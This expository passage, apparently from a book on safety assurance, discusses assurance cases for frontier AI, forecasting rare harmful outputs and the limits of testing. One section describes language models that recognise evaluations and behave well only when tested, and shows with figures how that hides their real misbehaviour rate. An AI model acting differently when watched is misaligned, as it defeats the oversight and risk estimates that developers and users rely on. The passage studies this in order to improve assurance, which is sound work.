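Much of the evidence therefore concerns the data rather than the code. The third step can provide only limited statistical evidence. If the network finds the runway on 30,000 independent approaches without an error, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that it fails on fewer than one approach in 10,000, a bound still far above 10⁻⁹. Images from the same approach closely resemble one another, so 30,000 images from 30 approaches provide much weaker evidence.

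A manufacturer that wanted to use such a network where an error could be catastrophic would need a separate check, such as a conventional program that compares the network's answer with satellite navigation. A second copy of the network would make the same mistakes. The monitor in the fifth step can check the light level or the camera angle, but not a feature of the runway that nobody thought to include when defining the conditions.

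### Frontier AI models

The largest general-purpose AI models are even harder to assess, because people use them for almost anything and nobody can list the conditions in advance. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby consider what developers of these models could borrow from critical systems engineering. They recommend assurance cases in the Assurance 2.0 style and want developers to decide what the system is, how good it has to be and how far anyone should trust it.

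They worry that developers define the system too narrowly. For a model that writes and runs code, the system also includes its access to other computers, the software that monitors it and the people who approve its work. They also find that developers have said too little about which risks are tolerable, and that developers' methods lack theories that could predict a model's behaviour. Nobody has a formula, like the one for crack growth, that predicts what a model will do in a situation unlike its tests, and a well-organised safety case can only show that it is missing.

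One statistical method tries to predict rare behaviour without such a theory. A developer may test a language model on thousands of requests before release, but users will send billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones, Meg Tong and colleagues estimate the probability that each test request produces a harmful answer, even when that probability is tiny. They then measure how the highest probability grows as they include more requests, and extrapolate to the number users will send.

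Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a 10⁻⁹ chance of producing the harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 10⁻⁶ chance. In their model, each tenfold increase in requests divides the exponent by the same factor, here 1.5:

| Requests | Chance of a harmful answer from the riskiest one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁹ |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁴ |
| 100,000 | 10⁻²·⁷, or about 1 in 500 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹·⁸, or about 1 in 60 |

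The developer gets a warning without having seen any harmful answers, which a count of failures can't provide. The forecasts held up when the number of requests increased by as much as a thousandfold. But the method assumes that the test requests come from the same population as the real ones, so users who deliberately search for harmful answers will find them sooner than the table suggests.

The same assumption also fails if a model can recognise tests. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, found that leading models could already distinguish test transcripts from real use much better than chance. Suppose a model misbehaves in one real task in a thousand, but recognises 99 per cent of tests and behaves well in those. In 10,000 tests the expected number of misbehaviours is 0.1, so there is about a 90 per cent chance of seeing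 none. The usual calculation would then put the rate below 3 in 10,000, less than a third of its true value. More tests of the same kind would eventually produce a failure, but the measured rate would still be about a hundredth of the true one.

In October 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was right as of July 2026. However, it called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

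METR agreed mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, and gave less weight to the company's safeguards and training. This argument is legitimate, and an engineer might similarly accept an unproven program in a system that can't do serious damage. But it no longer applies once a new model is capable enough to cause the harm, even if the old model had a clean record.
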